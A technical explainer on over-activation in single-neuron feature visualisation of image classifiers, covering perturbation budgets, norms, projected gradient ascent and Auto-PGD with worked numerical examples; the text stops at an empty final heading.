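# Over-activation in single-neuron feature visualisation and the role of the perturbation budget

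## What feature visualisation does and what a perturbation budget is

Feature visualisation is a way of finding out what one part of a neural network responds to. A computer constructs an image that makes that part respond strongly, and a person then looks at the image. Most of the networks studied this way are image classifiers, which assign a photograph a label such as "hummingbird" or "fireboat" from a fixed list. (ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind much of this work, has 1,000 labels in its usual form.) A classifier gets its settings from labelled examples, and nobody specifies which visual patterns it should rely on, so people have to examine the trained network to find out which ones it uses.

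The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) begins with experiments from the 1950s in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex. They found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call such pictures the cell's preferred stimuli. The search can be more systematic in an artificial network, because a computer can calculate how a neuron's response would change if any given pixel became slightly brighter.

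A neuron in an artificial network is a unit that outputs a single number. The network's weights are fixed after training, so that number depends only on the image and can be written as a function a(x), where x is the list of pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Neurons sit in layers, and each layer computes its outputs from those of the layer before. Much of the interest is in the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) calls this layer's list of outputs the network's representation of the image and treats what comes after it as a linear classifier, in which the score for "hummingbird" is a weighted sum of the penultimate outputs plus a constant. ResNet-50, a standard classifier design, has 2,048 neurons in this layer. If one of them responds to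 bird feeders and has a large positive weight for "hummingbird", a photograph of a feeder with no bird will raise the hummingbird score.

Researchers also sort photographs by a(x) and look at the top few. This helps, but a photograph contains more than one thing. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a photograph shows a bird on a branch, and the neuron could be responding to either. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, had the same problem with a picture of a cougar and some wires, where even a heat map of the pixels that activated the neuron covered both. When they altered the picture to raise the neuron's output, the result suggested that the neuron was responding to the wires.

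### The search for an image

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the technique under the name activation maximisation. In a notation that later authors favour, the problem is to

maximise a(x₀ + δ) over δ,

where x₀ is the start image and δ is the change, with one number for every pixel value. The finished picture is x₀ + δ. Writing it this way keeps what the researcher supplied apart from what the search added.

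The search itself runs by gradient ascent. The gradient of a at the current image is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the neuron's output rises as that value rises. The computer adds a small multiple of this list to the image, works out the gradient afresh at the new image, and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇a(xₜ),

with η the step size. Training a network uses the same calculus the other way about: it adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone, whereas activation maximisation freezes the weights and changes the pixels. The procedure can stop when the output reaches some target or when a set number of steps has passed. Neither rule guarantees the highest output attainable, since a(x) can have many local peaks, and where the search ends may depend on where it began. (It need not. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each neuron of their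 small networks and found, to their surprise, that most of them led to roughly the same pattern.)

Random noise is the oldest of the three kinds of start image researchers have used. Erhan and colleagues drew each pixel independently between 0 and 1, and *SALVE* (2025) still begins from noise. Singla and Feizi started from a photograph instead. This shows the neuron's pattern growing in a familiar setting, but the setting stays in the result, and a viewer cannot always tell what the search added. If the photograph already contains a bird feeder, for example, a stronger feeder in the result is weak evidence of what the neuron detects.

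The remaining option is to start from a uniform gray image, with every colour channel at 0.5. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call this start "non-informative and unbiased". They reason that a gray image contains no objects or edges, so anything a viewer recognises in the finished picture came from the search. But gray is neutral only in content, because the neuron's output on a gray image need not be zero.

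### Measuring how far the image has moved

Limiting the change δ requires a measure of its size, called a norm. Two norms matter for images. The L2 norm, written ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. The L∞ norm, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value of any entry.

Take an image of four gray pixels, each at 0.5, and consider three ways of changing it.

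| Change to the four pixels | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three images are equally far from gray in L2 distance, but not in L∞ distance. The top row turns one pixel fully white and leaves the others unchanged, while the bottom row changes every pixel by a modest amount. An L2 limit therefore caps the total change but lets the search concentrate it in a few pixels, whereas an L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel but allows all of them to change at once.

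A perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance, in a stated norm, that the optimised image may lie from the start image x₀. The problem is then to maximise the activation a(x₀ + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The usual method is projected gradient ascent, which takes ordinary gradient steps and moves the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step takes it outside the budget.

A value of ε means little without the norm, the range of the pixel values and the size of the image. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, an image has 150,528 separate values across its three colour channels. An L2 budget of 30 is fairly tight for an image of this size, though it sounds large beside the four-pixel example. Spread evenly, it changes each value by less than 0.08 on the scale from 0 to 1. Concentrated in one place, it could turn a gray patch about 34 pixels square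 completely black or white.

Activation maximisation has used limits of this general kind from the start. Erhan and colleagues searched for inputs of bounded norm, and after every step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the examples in their dataset. This fixed the norm of the image x itself, which is its distance from an all-zero image. A perturbation budget instead limits the distance from the start image, so the choice of start image partly determines which images the search can produce.

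In research on classifier security, an adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the network's classification. A robust network is trained on worst-case small perturbations of its inputs, a procedure called adversarial training, so that slight alterations change its outputs much less.

Adversarial training also has a radius, which authors commonly write as ε, so it is easily confused with the perturbation budget. Singla and Feizi, for instance, used a ResNet-50 trained at an L2 radius of 3. That radius is a training setting and does not limit the images later made with the network. They use "feature attack" to mean activation maximisation of one neuron in such a network, usually starting from a photograph.

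### The claim about a budget of 30

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for spurious features, which accompany an object in the training photographs without being part of it but which the classifier treats as evidence for the label. Their leading example is the bird feeder. As one step in a longer procedure, they generated images by starting from gray and limiting each search to an L2 distance of 30. They maximised neural PCA components. A component is a direction of variation in a class's weighted penultimate-layer features, so it combines many neurons.

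In the conference version of the paper, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) write that the budget of 30 is small "to avoid the overactivation of feature attacks maximizing the output of individual ...". The wording in the preprint is nearly the same.

This claim is a single sentence in a paper about spurious features, and the main text does not define over-activation. The sentence cites a figure that shows component images beside feature attacks for the classes koala, indigo bunting and mountain bike. The caption says that a feature attack looks much like the training photograph that activates the neuron most, and so adds less new information, but it does not mention over-activation. The claim may well be right, but nobody can check it without first deciding what "over-activation" means.

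A neuron's natural range is the span of its outputs on a validation set of real photographs held back from training. Over-activation can be defined as driving the neuron above this range, together with the exaggerated image that results. If M is the neuron's highest output on any photograph in the set, the search has over-activated the neuron when a(x₀ + δ) > M. When M is positive, the ratio a(x₀ + δ)/M gives a rough idea of how severe the over-activation is. M depends on the set, since a larger or more varied one may contain a photograph that produces a higher output.

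In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a network that predicts human brain activity from video, rather than a classifier. They searched for still images that would maximise its prediction for the fusiform face area, a region of cortex that responds preferentially to faces. The best image from their main runs reached 0.339, roughly four times the 0.080 reached by a portrait photograph prepared in the same way. This gives a sense of the scale of the overshoot, but it does not measure over-activation in the strict sense, because the target was an average over 104 points of cortex rather than a single neuron. One portrait also does not establish a natural range, and another photograph might have scored higher.

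### Noise and exaggeration

A visualisation can be hard to read because it is meaningless noise or because it grossly exaggerates a recognisable pattern. These two problems are easy to confuse. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that optimisation can produce "highly activating but out-of-distribution artifacts", a description that fits both.

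Nguyen and colleagues show a clear case of noise. They started from a random image and maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early classifier. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained static. Other images in their survey are closer to exaggeration. These were made with extra terms that favour smoother or less extreme pixels, and they show several pieces of pepper scattered across one frame. No ordinary photograph looks like that, but a viewer can name the vegetable and may learn something about which parts of it count, perhaps its shiny green skin.

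Both faults can occur in one picture. When Bladon and Bent allowed their search to use colour, the image had recognisable eyes, nose and mouth under a pink and teal tint and a high-frequency overlay. They attributed the overlay to the extra freedom that colour gives the search. The predicted response was 0.343, close to the 0.339 for the grayscale image, which has no overlay. Someone therefore has to look at a picture to tell which fault it has, because the size of the response is not enough.

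Neuhaus and colleagues address noise and over-activation separately. They chose a robust network because a non-robust one "would only produce semantically meaningless adversarial noise", and they set the budget of 30 to counter over-activation. Their claim about the budget therefore concerns exaggeration in a network that already produces readable images. A tight budget would do little to prevent noise in an ordinary network, since Engstrom and colleagues found that images that strongly activated the chosen neuron often still resembled the start image.

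## Why maximising one neuron drives it past its natural range

The overshoot occurs even in a neuron whose output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so it does not depend on anything particular to deep networks. The search changes the image only in ways that raise the neuron's output, whereas most of the differences between a photograph and a gray image have no effect on that output.

### A neuron that is a weighted sum

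The output of such a neuron is a(x) = w·x + b. Here w is a list with one weight per pixel value, w·x is the sum of each weight times its pixel value, and b is a constant. Moving from the gray image x₀ to x₀ + δ changes the output by

w·δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ.

Both norms are L2 norms, and θ is the angle between the change δ and the weights w. The cosine is 1 when δ points in the same direction as w and 0 when the two are perpendicular, in which case the output does not change. The largest possible rise for a given distance ε is therefore ε‖w‖. Gradient ascent moves the image in the direction that produces this rise, because the gradient of a weighted sum is w at every image.

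A photograph at distance r from gray raises the output by r‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and the photograph's displacement from gray, and cos θ is small. With n pixel values, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/√n, or 0.0026 for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image. A photograph of whatever the neuron detects has a much larger cosine, but it also contains a background, shadows and an object in one particular pose, and most of this moves the image away from gray without moving it along w.

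As an invented example, suppose ‖w‖ = 1 and the photograph with the highest output lies at a distance r = 100 from gray, with cos θ = 0.1. At that distance, pixel values typically differ from gray by about 0.26, which is ordinary contrast for a photograph. A cosine of 0.1 is nearly forty times the chance level, but the photograph's difference from gray still has a component of only 10 along w. The component perpendicular to w has length 99.5 and adds nothing to the output.

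| Image (illustrative) | Distance from gray | Rise in output | Multiple of the photograph's rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best photograph | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Optimised, ε = 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Optimised, ε = 30 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Optimised, limited only by the pixel range | 194 | about 155 | about 15 |

The last row has no budget, so the search stops only when every pixel value has reached 0 or 1. The best image has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative, so each value contributes half the absolute size of its weight. If the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the total is ½√(2n/π), or about 155. This ceiling depends on how the weights are distributed, and a neuron with the same ‖w‖ but with all its weight on a tenth of the pixel values could rise by only about 49.

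In general, the optimised image activates the neuron more than the best photograph once ε exceeds r cos θ, and at equal distances its rise in activation is 1/cos θ times as large. A budget limits the overshoot in direct proportion to ε, but no value of ε prevents it for every neuron, because r cos θ varies between neurons. In this example, a budget of 30, the value that Neuhaus and colleagues chose, still allows a rise three times the photograph's.

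### Networks built from ReLUs

Neurons deep in a classifier are not weighted sums of pixels, because the network applies a nonlinear function between one weighted sum and the next. In many networks this function is the ReLU, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) starts from the known property that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. The input space divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Crossing a boundary switches some ReLU on or off, which changes the weights. The derivation above therefore holds inside any one region, with the local gradient in place of w.

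A lemma in the same paper describes what happens over longer distances. If any input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it moves outwards along a straight line, or ray, and beyond some point the ray stays in a single region for good. This is because the regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it, and there are finitely many regions, so the line eventually runs out of new ones. The same argument works for a line that starts anywhere, including gray. In the final region the neuron's output changes at a constant rate, so it rises without limit, stays level or falls without limit.

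A classifier uses the softmax function to turn its class scores f₁, f₂, … into confidences, giving class k the share exp(fₖ)/Σ exp(fᵣ). In the paper's main theorem, Hein and colleagues prove that, for almost every starting input, the confidence in some class approaches 100% as the scaling factor grows, provided that no region gives two classes identical weights. The network therefore becomes almost certain about inputs arbitrarily far from its training data.

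The lemma applies to a single neuron, but the theorem does not. Confidence depends only on the differences between class scores, so if two scores fall as −2t and −3t, the confidence in the first class still approaches 100%. A single neuron's output is not compared with other scores, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to rise. In a ResNet-50, each penultimate output is an average of ReLU outputs and cannot be negative, so along any ray it must eventually stay level or rise. Gradient ascent favours directions in which the output is already rising. This makes continued growth likely but does not guarantee it, and searches do level off in practice. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that visualises the class outputs of the classifier Inception-V3, the objective had reached a plateau by 2,000 steps.

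Images also cannot be scaled up indefinitely, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason, and they tested how much the limits help to prevent high confidence. They took images of uniform random noise and scaled each one up until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 collection) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then moved every pixel value back into the permitted range. On each of the four datasets they used, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still produced a confidence above 95%.

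Keeping images within the pixel range therefore did not prevent overconfidence, at least for small images, though this evidence concerns the networks' confidence rather than the output of one neuron. Changing the training helped more. When the same researchers trained the networks to be unsure about noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence, the share of overconfident images fell to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on the digits, but only to about half on the house numbers.

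### How far optimised images exceed photographs

The clearest figure for classifiers comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). The study used Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, to compare images from a popular visualisation method with the ImageNet validation photographs that produced the most extreme responses. The optimised images almost always produced activations about ten times as large. The target was the average of a feature map (the outputs of one detector at every position in the image), which is similar but not identical to the single-neuron case. The linear example above gives a ratio of the same order at the pixel limits, but it doesn't confirm this result because the cosine in the example was a free choice.

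Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, gave no ratio between optimised and natural activations, but they showed that the gap is wide enough for a detector to respond to optimised images and not to natural ones. Working with a ResNet-50, they added a second detector to each of the 512 units in one layer. A large negative constant kept the added detector at zero unless the original unit was very strongly active, which happened during feature visualisation but not on natural images. The added detectors then controlled the optimisation, and all 512 units produced nearly the same picture. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs did not change. If photographs had often activated the units as strongly as optimised images did, they would have switched on the added detectors too.

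When the same experiment was run on a robust ResNet-50, trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, the activations from optimised images and from photographs were closer together. For some units, a few photographs activated the unit slightly more than the visualisation did. Geirhos and colleagues therefore had to set the switch by the 99th percentile of the natural activations instead of the maximum, and accuracy fell from 63.92% to 63.78%.

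The remark by Neuhaus and colleagues about over-activation concerns feature attacks on robust networks, where the overshoot appears to be smaller than in ordinary networks and some neurons may not overshoot at all. This does not show that the remark is wrong, since the robust networks and the search methods differ. But the tenfold figure from an ordinary Inception-V1 is a poor guide to how large a problem a budget of 30 is supposed to solve.

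Bladon and Bent's optimised image drove the simulated face area about four times as hard as a portrait photograph, even though their search had restraints built in. It subtracted the average response of the rest of the cortex from the quantity being maximised, and it penalised strong components in the image's frequency spectrum. The size of the ratio depends heavily on the comparison. A line drawing of a face gave a predicted response of 0.039, about half the photograph's, and random noise gave −0.020. The optimised image's response was nearly nine times the drawing's, and 3.6 times the photograph's if both are measured from the noise level instead of from zero. Ratios for classifier neurons have the same problem when the output on an empty image is not zero.

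### Whether optimised images and photographs follow the same route

An output ten times the natural maximum could come from a much stronger version of the usual pattern or from something that doesn't occur in photographs. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues looked at the intermediate layers. If an optimised picture of a cat raises the "cat" output for the usual reasons, it should activate much the same units in those layers as photographs of cats do. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten visualisations for each class output of Inception-V1, and recorded the activations at every layer. They then computed the rank correlation between the activations for different images, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

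The visualisations' similarity scores stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the low-scoring layers, an optimised cat was no more like a photographed cat than a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane would be. Some of the difference in the early layers is harmless, since an optimised image can have odd colours and edges and still depict a cat well. But the low scores extended into layers that other researchers describe as responding to parts of objects.

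A reviewer suggested that any unfamiliar image might fail this test, so the team repeated the analysis with two more collections of photographs. One of them, NINCO, contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled one another far more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, so an ordinary change of subject matter does not explain the result.

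However, the test does not isolate over-activation, because it used finished visualisations from an ordinary network and did not track similarity as the activation rose. The images may have left the natural route long before they passed the natural maximum. Another result in the paper supports this possibility. A small classifier trained to tell photographs from visualisations taken at all stages of the search was right 99.5% of the time, even though visualisations from the early steps have had little chance to reach an extreme activation.

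There is also a mathematical reason to be careful with an image from far above the natural range. The highest point of a function gives very little information about the rest of it. Geirhos and colleagues prove this by constructing pairs of functions that have the same lowest and highest values at the same inputs. One function stays at its minimum until halfway between those inputs and then climbs, while the other has already reached its maximum by halfway. A perfect feature visualisation would still be the same for both. This is a worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often trained networks come close to it.

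### Why a stronger response can be harder to read

Researchers often describe three faults in optimised images: saturated colours, one pattern repeated across the frame, and unrelated patterns drawn together. They identify these faults by eye, and the explanations are mostly conjecture, though the linear neuron example helps show which faults a perturbation budget could be expected to fix.

Saturation has the simplest explanation. While the budget is small, the change to the image is a scaled copy of the weights w, so the pixels with the largest weights change most. Once every pixel reaches its limit, the output is at its highest, but the image shows only the sign of each weight. Each colour channel is then fully on or fully off, which leaves at most eight colours, and pixels with large weights can no longer be told apart from pixels with small ones.

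Geirhos and colleagues built neurons of nearly this kind to show that a visualisation can be made to display anything. They used pictures, including the *Mona Lisa*, as the weights of a single filter that covered the whole image, and feature visualisation recovered the pictures. They stopped the search for these neurons after 6 or 32 steps instead of the usual 512, because longer runs gave similar but oversaturated images. They picked the stopping points by eye and remark that there is no principled way to choose them. In the extreme case, where such a filter had only positive weights, the image with the highest possible output would be blank white.

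The design of the network is a likely cause of repetition. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 applies the same detectors at 49 positions in a 7 by 7 grid, and each penultimate neuron outputs the average over the grid. If a bird feeder raised the response at only one position, it would add one forty-ninth of that increase to the average, and feeders at every position would add 49 times as much. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the image. Nguyen and colleagues similarly conjecture that adding more local details is an easy way to raise an activation, while a single coherent object requires coordinated changes to many pixels.

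Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, found the effect in MobileNet, a small classifier. Maximising its "ladybug" and "monarch butterfly" outputs produced images with several insects in each, while images from InceptionV3 had more coherent layouts. They interpret the repetition as a sign that MobileNet relies heavily on local features. This interpretation is compatible with the explanation from averaging, and we cannot distinguish the two from the images alone. Neither they nor Nguyen and colleagues report whether the number of copies increases as the activation rises.

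Mixed patterns arise because a neuron can have more than one trigger. Nguyen and colleagues call a neuron multifaceted when it responds strongly to several distinct kinds of image. Their example is a face detector in CaffeNet that responds to both people and lions. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if its triggers are unrelated concepts. Suppose a neuron adds its responses to two perpendicular patterns u and v, each of length 1, so that its weight vector is w = (u + v)/√2. A change of length ε along u alone raises the output by about 0.71ε, whereas a change of the same length that mixes u and v equally raises it by ε. The optimal image therefore contains both patterns, even if no photograph does. But if the neuron outputs only the larger of the two responses, adding the second pattern doesn't help, and the search will end with only one of them.

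Maximising a neuron can combine several of its triggers in one image. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, maximising the "lemon" output produced a picture with lemons near and far, some whole and some sliced. But different random starts often lead to much the same image, as in the experiments by Erhan and colleagues, so a neuron's other triggers may never appear.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe a related problem, in which the image activates neurons other than the target. Maximising the output for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike, and the "impala" output can be the higher of the two. A viewer then cannot tell from the picture which features are specific to the chosen neuron.

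In the linear case, a smaller budget would prevent saturation but would not remove repeated or mixed patterns. When the budget is too small for the pixel limits to matter, the best change points along w, so if w contains two patterns, reducing ε makes both fainter without removing either. A budget could do more in a deep network, where a pattern may have to reach some strength before it affects the neuron, but none of these papers tests this.

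The clearest face that Bladon and Bent obtained did not have the highest activation among their runs, and they recommend choosing representative images by inspection instead of by activation. But images with lower activation are not always easier to read. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the search at the level of activation that photographs reach, the images had low contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features.

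The linear example suggests why. In it, the optimised image matches the best photograph's activation at ε = 10. Spread over 150,528 values, this is a typical change of 0.026 per value, or about 7 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file, which would be difficult to see on a gray background. For a neuron like this one, an image within the natural range would be too faint to read, so a legible one would have to over-activate the neuron to some degree.

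## How projected gradient ascent enforces a budget

If a readable image has to over-activate the neuron to some degree, we need to control how far the search goes. Projected gradient ascent does this by applying a projection after each gradient step.

The usual form of projected gradient ascent comes from research on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* to find the small change to an image that most increases a classifier's error. They describe it as projected gradient descent on the negative of the error, which is why it is abbreviated PGD even when it is used for ascent. Feature visualisation uses the same method to maximise the neuron's output a(x) instead of the error.

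### The steps of the algorithm

The researcher supplies a start image x₀, a budget ε, a step size η and a number of steps N. With an L2 budget, the procedure is:

```
x ← x₀
repeat N times:
    g ← gradient of a at x
    x ← x + η · g / ‖g‖₂              (step of length η)
    δ ← x − x₀
    if ‖δ‖₂ > ε:  δ ← δ · ε / ‖δ‖₂    (project onto the ball)
    x ← x₀ + δ
    clip every value of x to [0, 1]
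return x
```

Dividing the gradient by its own length gives every step the same length, η. Otherwise one value of η could hurl the image across the ball for a sensitive neuron and barely move it for another. (The division fails if the gradient is exactly zero. This can happen on a plain gray image if every ReLU that feeds the neuron is off, and the search then needs a different start, such as gray with a little noise.)

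The permitted images form a ball of radius ε around x₀. For any point outside the ball, the nearest point in the ball lies on the straight line to the centre. The projection therefore multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it to length ε without changing its direction.

For example, a four-pixel image starts at gray, with ε = 0.6 and η = 0.35. Earlier steps have brought it to (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5), where the gradient is (6, 2, −3, 0). The gradient has length 7, so the step is 0.35/7 = 0.05 times the gradient, or (0.3, 0.1, −0.15, 0).

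| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | L2 distance from gray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.447 |
| After the gradient step | 1.200 | 0.800 | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.776 |
| After rescaling δ by 0.6/0.776 | 1.041 | 0.732 | 0.384 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| After clipping to [0, 1] | 1.000 | 0.732 | 0.384 | 0.500 | 0.563 |

Clipping cannot push the image back out of the ball, because it only moves values closer to their starting points. However, it leaves some of the budget unused, 0.037 in this case. If clipping comes before rescaling, the same step ends at a distance of exactly 0.6.

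*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) proves that under an L2 budget either order gives a permitted image, but not always the nearest one. It also reports that, in practice, clipping first comes much closer. In the example, the nearest permitted image has δ = (0.5, 0.297, −0.148, 0), and clipping first gives (0.498, 0.299, −0.149, 0). Under an L∞ budget, both orders give the nearest permitted image, because each value has its own lower and upper limit.

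The order of projecting and clipping hardly matters for a small L2 budget on a full-sized image. If the neuron is a weighted sum with Gaussian weights, a budget of 30 leaves practically none of the 150,528 values outside the pixel range, and a budget of 100 leaves about one in twenty. The order matters more under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. *Mind the box* (2021) reports that, in simulations of steps that alter only a few values, projecting and then clipping left the image far inside the L1 ball, even though the nearest permitted point was on its surface.

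The search continues after the image reaches the edge of the ball. Rescaling cancels the part of each later step that points straight outwards but leaves the sideways part, so the image moves along the surface. The total change stays fixed while the search shifts some of it from pixels that contribute little to the neuron's output to pixels that contribute more. Ignoring pixel limits, the image settles where the gradient points in the same direction as δ. For a neuron that is a weighted sum, this holds after the first step from gray. In a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so the search may still change the image considerably after reaching the edge.

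### Letting the algorithm choose its step size

In fixed-step PGD, the researcher has to choose the step size η, and it is easy to choose badly. With a very small η the image may never reach the edge of the ball, while a large one can make it jump back and forth over a peak. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets the step size automatically. Neuhaus and colleagues used APGD with 200 steps to generate the images on which they based their claim about over-activation.

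APGD begins with a step size of 2ε, the diameter of the ball. A first step of that length from gray leaves the ball, and the projection returns the search to the surface, or slightly inside it if clipping also changes the result. Each later move combines the new projected step, weighted 0.75, with the previous move, weighted 0.25. This momentum steadies the search while the steps are large.

The algorithm reviews its progress at checkpoints that come closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 200 steps they fall at steps 44, 82, 114, 140, 160, 174, 186 and 198. At each one it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

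1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best value found so far has not improved since.

After a halving, the search restarts from the best image it has found. With ε = 30, the step size starts at 60 and would end at about 0.23 if every checkpoint triggered a halving. The search therefore explores the whole ball early in the run and refines the best image later. APGD also returns the best image found, whereas the simple loop above returns the last one, even if an earlier image activated the neuron more.

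The constants in these rules are also choices, but Croce and Hein used the same values throughout. In one comparison, they gave ordinary PGD with momentum 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. APGD reached a higher error on all four networks. In a wider test on 43 networks, it beat the best of six fixed-step variants on 32 when both maximised the standard training loss. Most of the exceptions were networks whose defences obscure the gradient, for which a step size of 2ε worked best. These tests all used L∞ attacks on classifiers. APGD was also usually the best method under L2 budgets, but Croce and Hein did not test it on feature visualisation.

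The researcher still has to choose N, and the checkpoints move with it, so a 200-step search differs from the first 200 steps of a 1,000-step search. Longer runs climb more slowly but end higher. Liang and colleagues recorded the step at which APGD found its best value on each of 88 small photographs and 85 ImageNet photographs. This step varied from image to image, and the usual default often stopped the search too early (Croce and Hein used 100 steps in their standard test). Even limits of 500 steps for the small photographs and 1,000 for the larger ones could be too low.

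Over-activation depends on the search as well as the budget, because a better search finds a higher activation inside the same ball. Two researchers who both report a budget of 30 may push the same neuron to different levels if one of them uses a badly tuned fixed step.

Searches within the same budget may produce different images. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final errors for each image clustered tightly. Yet the end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, and the changes to the image were nearly perpendicular to one another. If neurons behave in the same way, quite different images within one budget could activate a neuron almost equally. A search that always starts from plain gray would not reveal this, because it follows the same route every time.

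### Three limits on the distance

The budget is one of three limits on how far the image can move. The second is the length of the search. A normalised step moves the image by η, and neither rescaling nor clipping can take it farther from x₀, so after N steps the distance is at most Nη. The third is the pixel range. From gray, no value can change by more than 0.5, which puts the farthest possible image at

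0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194

for a 224 by 224 colour image. Two images of this size can be at most √150,528 ≈ 388 apart, and only if every value is 0 in one and 1 in the other. When the search starts from a photograph, the limit lies between these figures. If every value of the photograph is either 0.25 or 0.75, for instance, each can move by at most 0.75, and the farthest image is 291 away.

The reachable distance is therefore no greater than the smallest of ε, Nη and the pixel limit. The following invented searches all start from gray:

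| ε | Steps × step size | Pixel limit | Greatest possible distance | Limit that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 200 × 0.5 = 100 | 194 | 30 | Budget |
| 30 | 200 × 0.1 = 20 | 194 | 20 | Length of the search |
| 400 | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 194 | 194 | Pixel range |

The projection never operates in the second search, so raising ε to 300 would produce the same picture. At this image size, an ε of 194 or more has no effect on any search that starts from gray, and an ε of 388 or more has no effect on a search from any start image. Readers therefore also need the step size, the number of steps and the start image to interpret a published ε.

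The pixel limit and the effect of a given ε both depend on image size. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* enlarged its images from 224 to 768 pixels a side, which raises the limit, measured as a distance from gray, to 665. A budget of 30, spread evenly, would change each value by 0.077 at the smaller size but by 0.023 at the larger. To keep the same change per value, ε must grow in proportion to the image's side length, to about 103.

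### Few steps as an unstated budget

A search with no ε may still have a tight budget. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, visualised neurons in networks that control simulated robot arms. They took 20 normalised steps of length 0.1, so the gradient could move the image by at most 2 in total, or an average of about 0.018 for each of the 12,288 values in a 64 by 64 colour image. They call the method projected gradient ascent, but their only projection is the clipping to [0, 1], so a search described by that name does not necessarily have a budget.

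The bound of 2 applies only to the gradient steps. Dai and colleagues started from random noise and also rescaled, shifted and blurred the image at every step. Such noise lies about 32 from gray, and blurring pulls it towards gray, so the blur could easily move the image farther than the gradient steps did. Finding out how far such a search went therefore requires measuring the distance on the finished image.

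Without normalisation, each step has length η‖∇a‖, so even the gradient's contribution has no fixed bound. With the same N and η, the search moves farther for a sensitive neuron than for an insensitive one, so stopping after a fixed number of steps gives each neuron a different budget. Geirhos and colleagues limited distance in this indirect way when they stopped some of their searches early.

An early-stopped image and a budgeted image can differ even at the same distance from the start. A budgeted search can pass through the image where early stopping would have ended and then continue along the surface of the ball, so if it keeps its best result, its activation will be at least as high. For a given distance, early stopping may therefore give less over-activation, but the image is also less representative of what the neuron responds to most within that distance.

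*Human-aligned Deep Learning*, by contrast, loosened these limits, enlarging the image and running 10,000 steps instead of 2,000. The pictures show objects at several scales and angles on a gray background. The "screw" image has large and small screws seen from above and from both sides, and the "ox" image has close-ups of horns, hair and a head. The thesis attributes the mixture of views to the larger image, and the richer detail and colour to the extra steps. Since both settings changed together, the pictures alone cannot confirm that division. They do suggest that a flat activation curve doesn't reliably show that the image has finished changing, because at the normal size the curve had already levelled off by 2,000 steps.

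### Limiting the whole image

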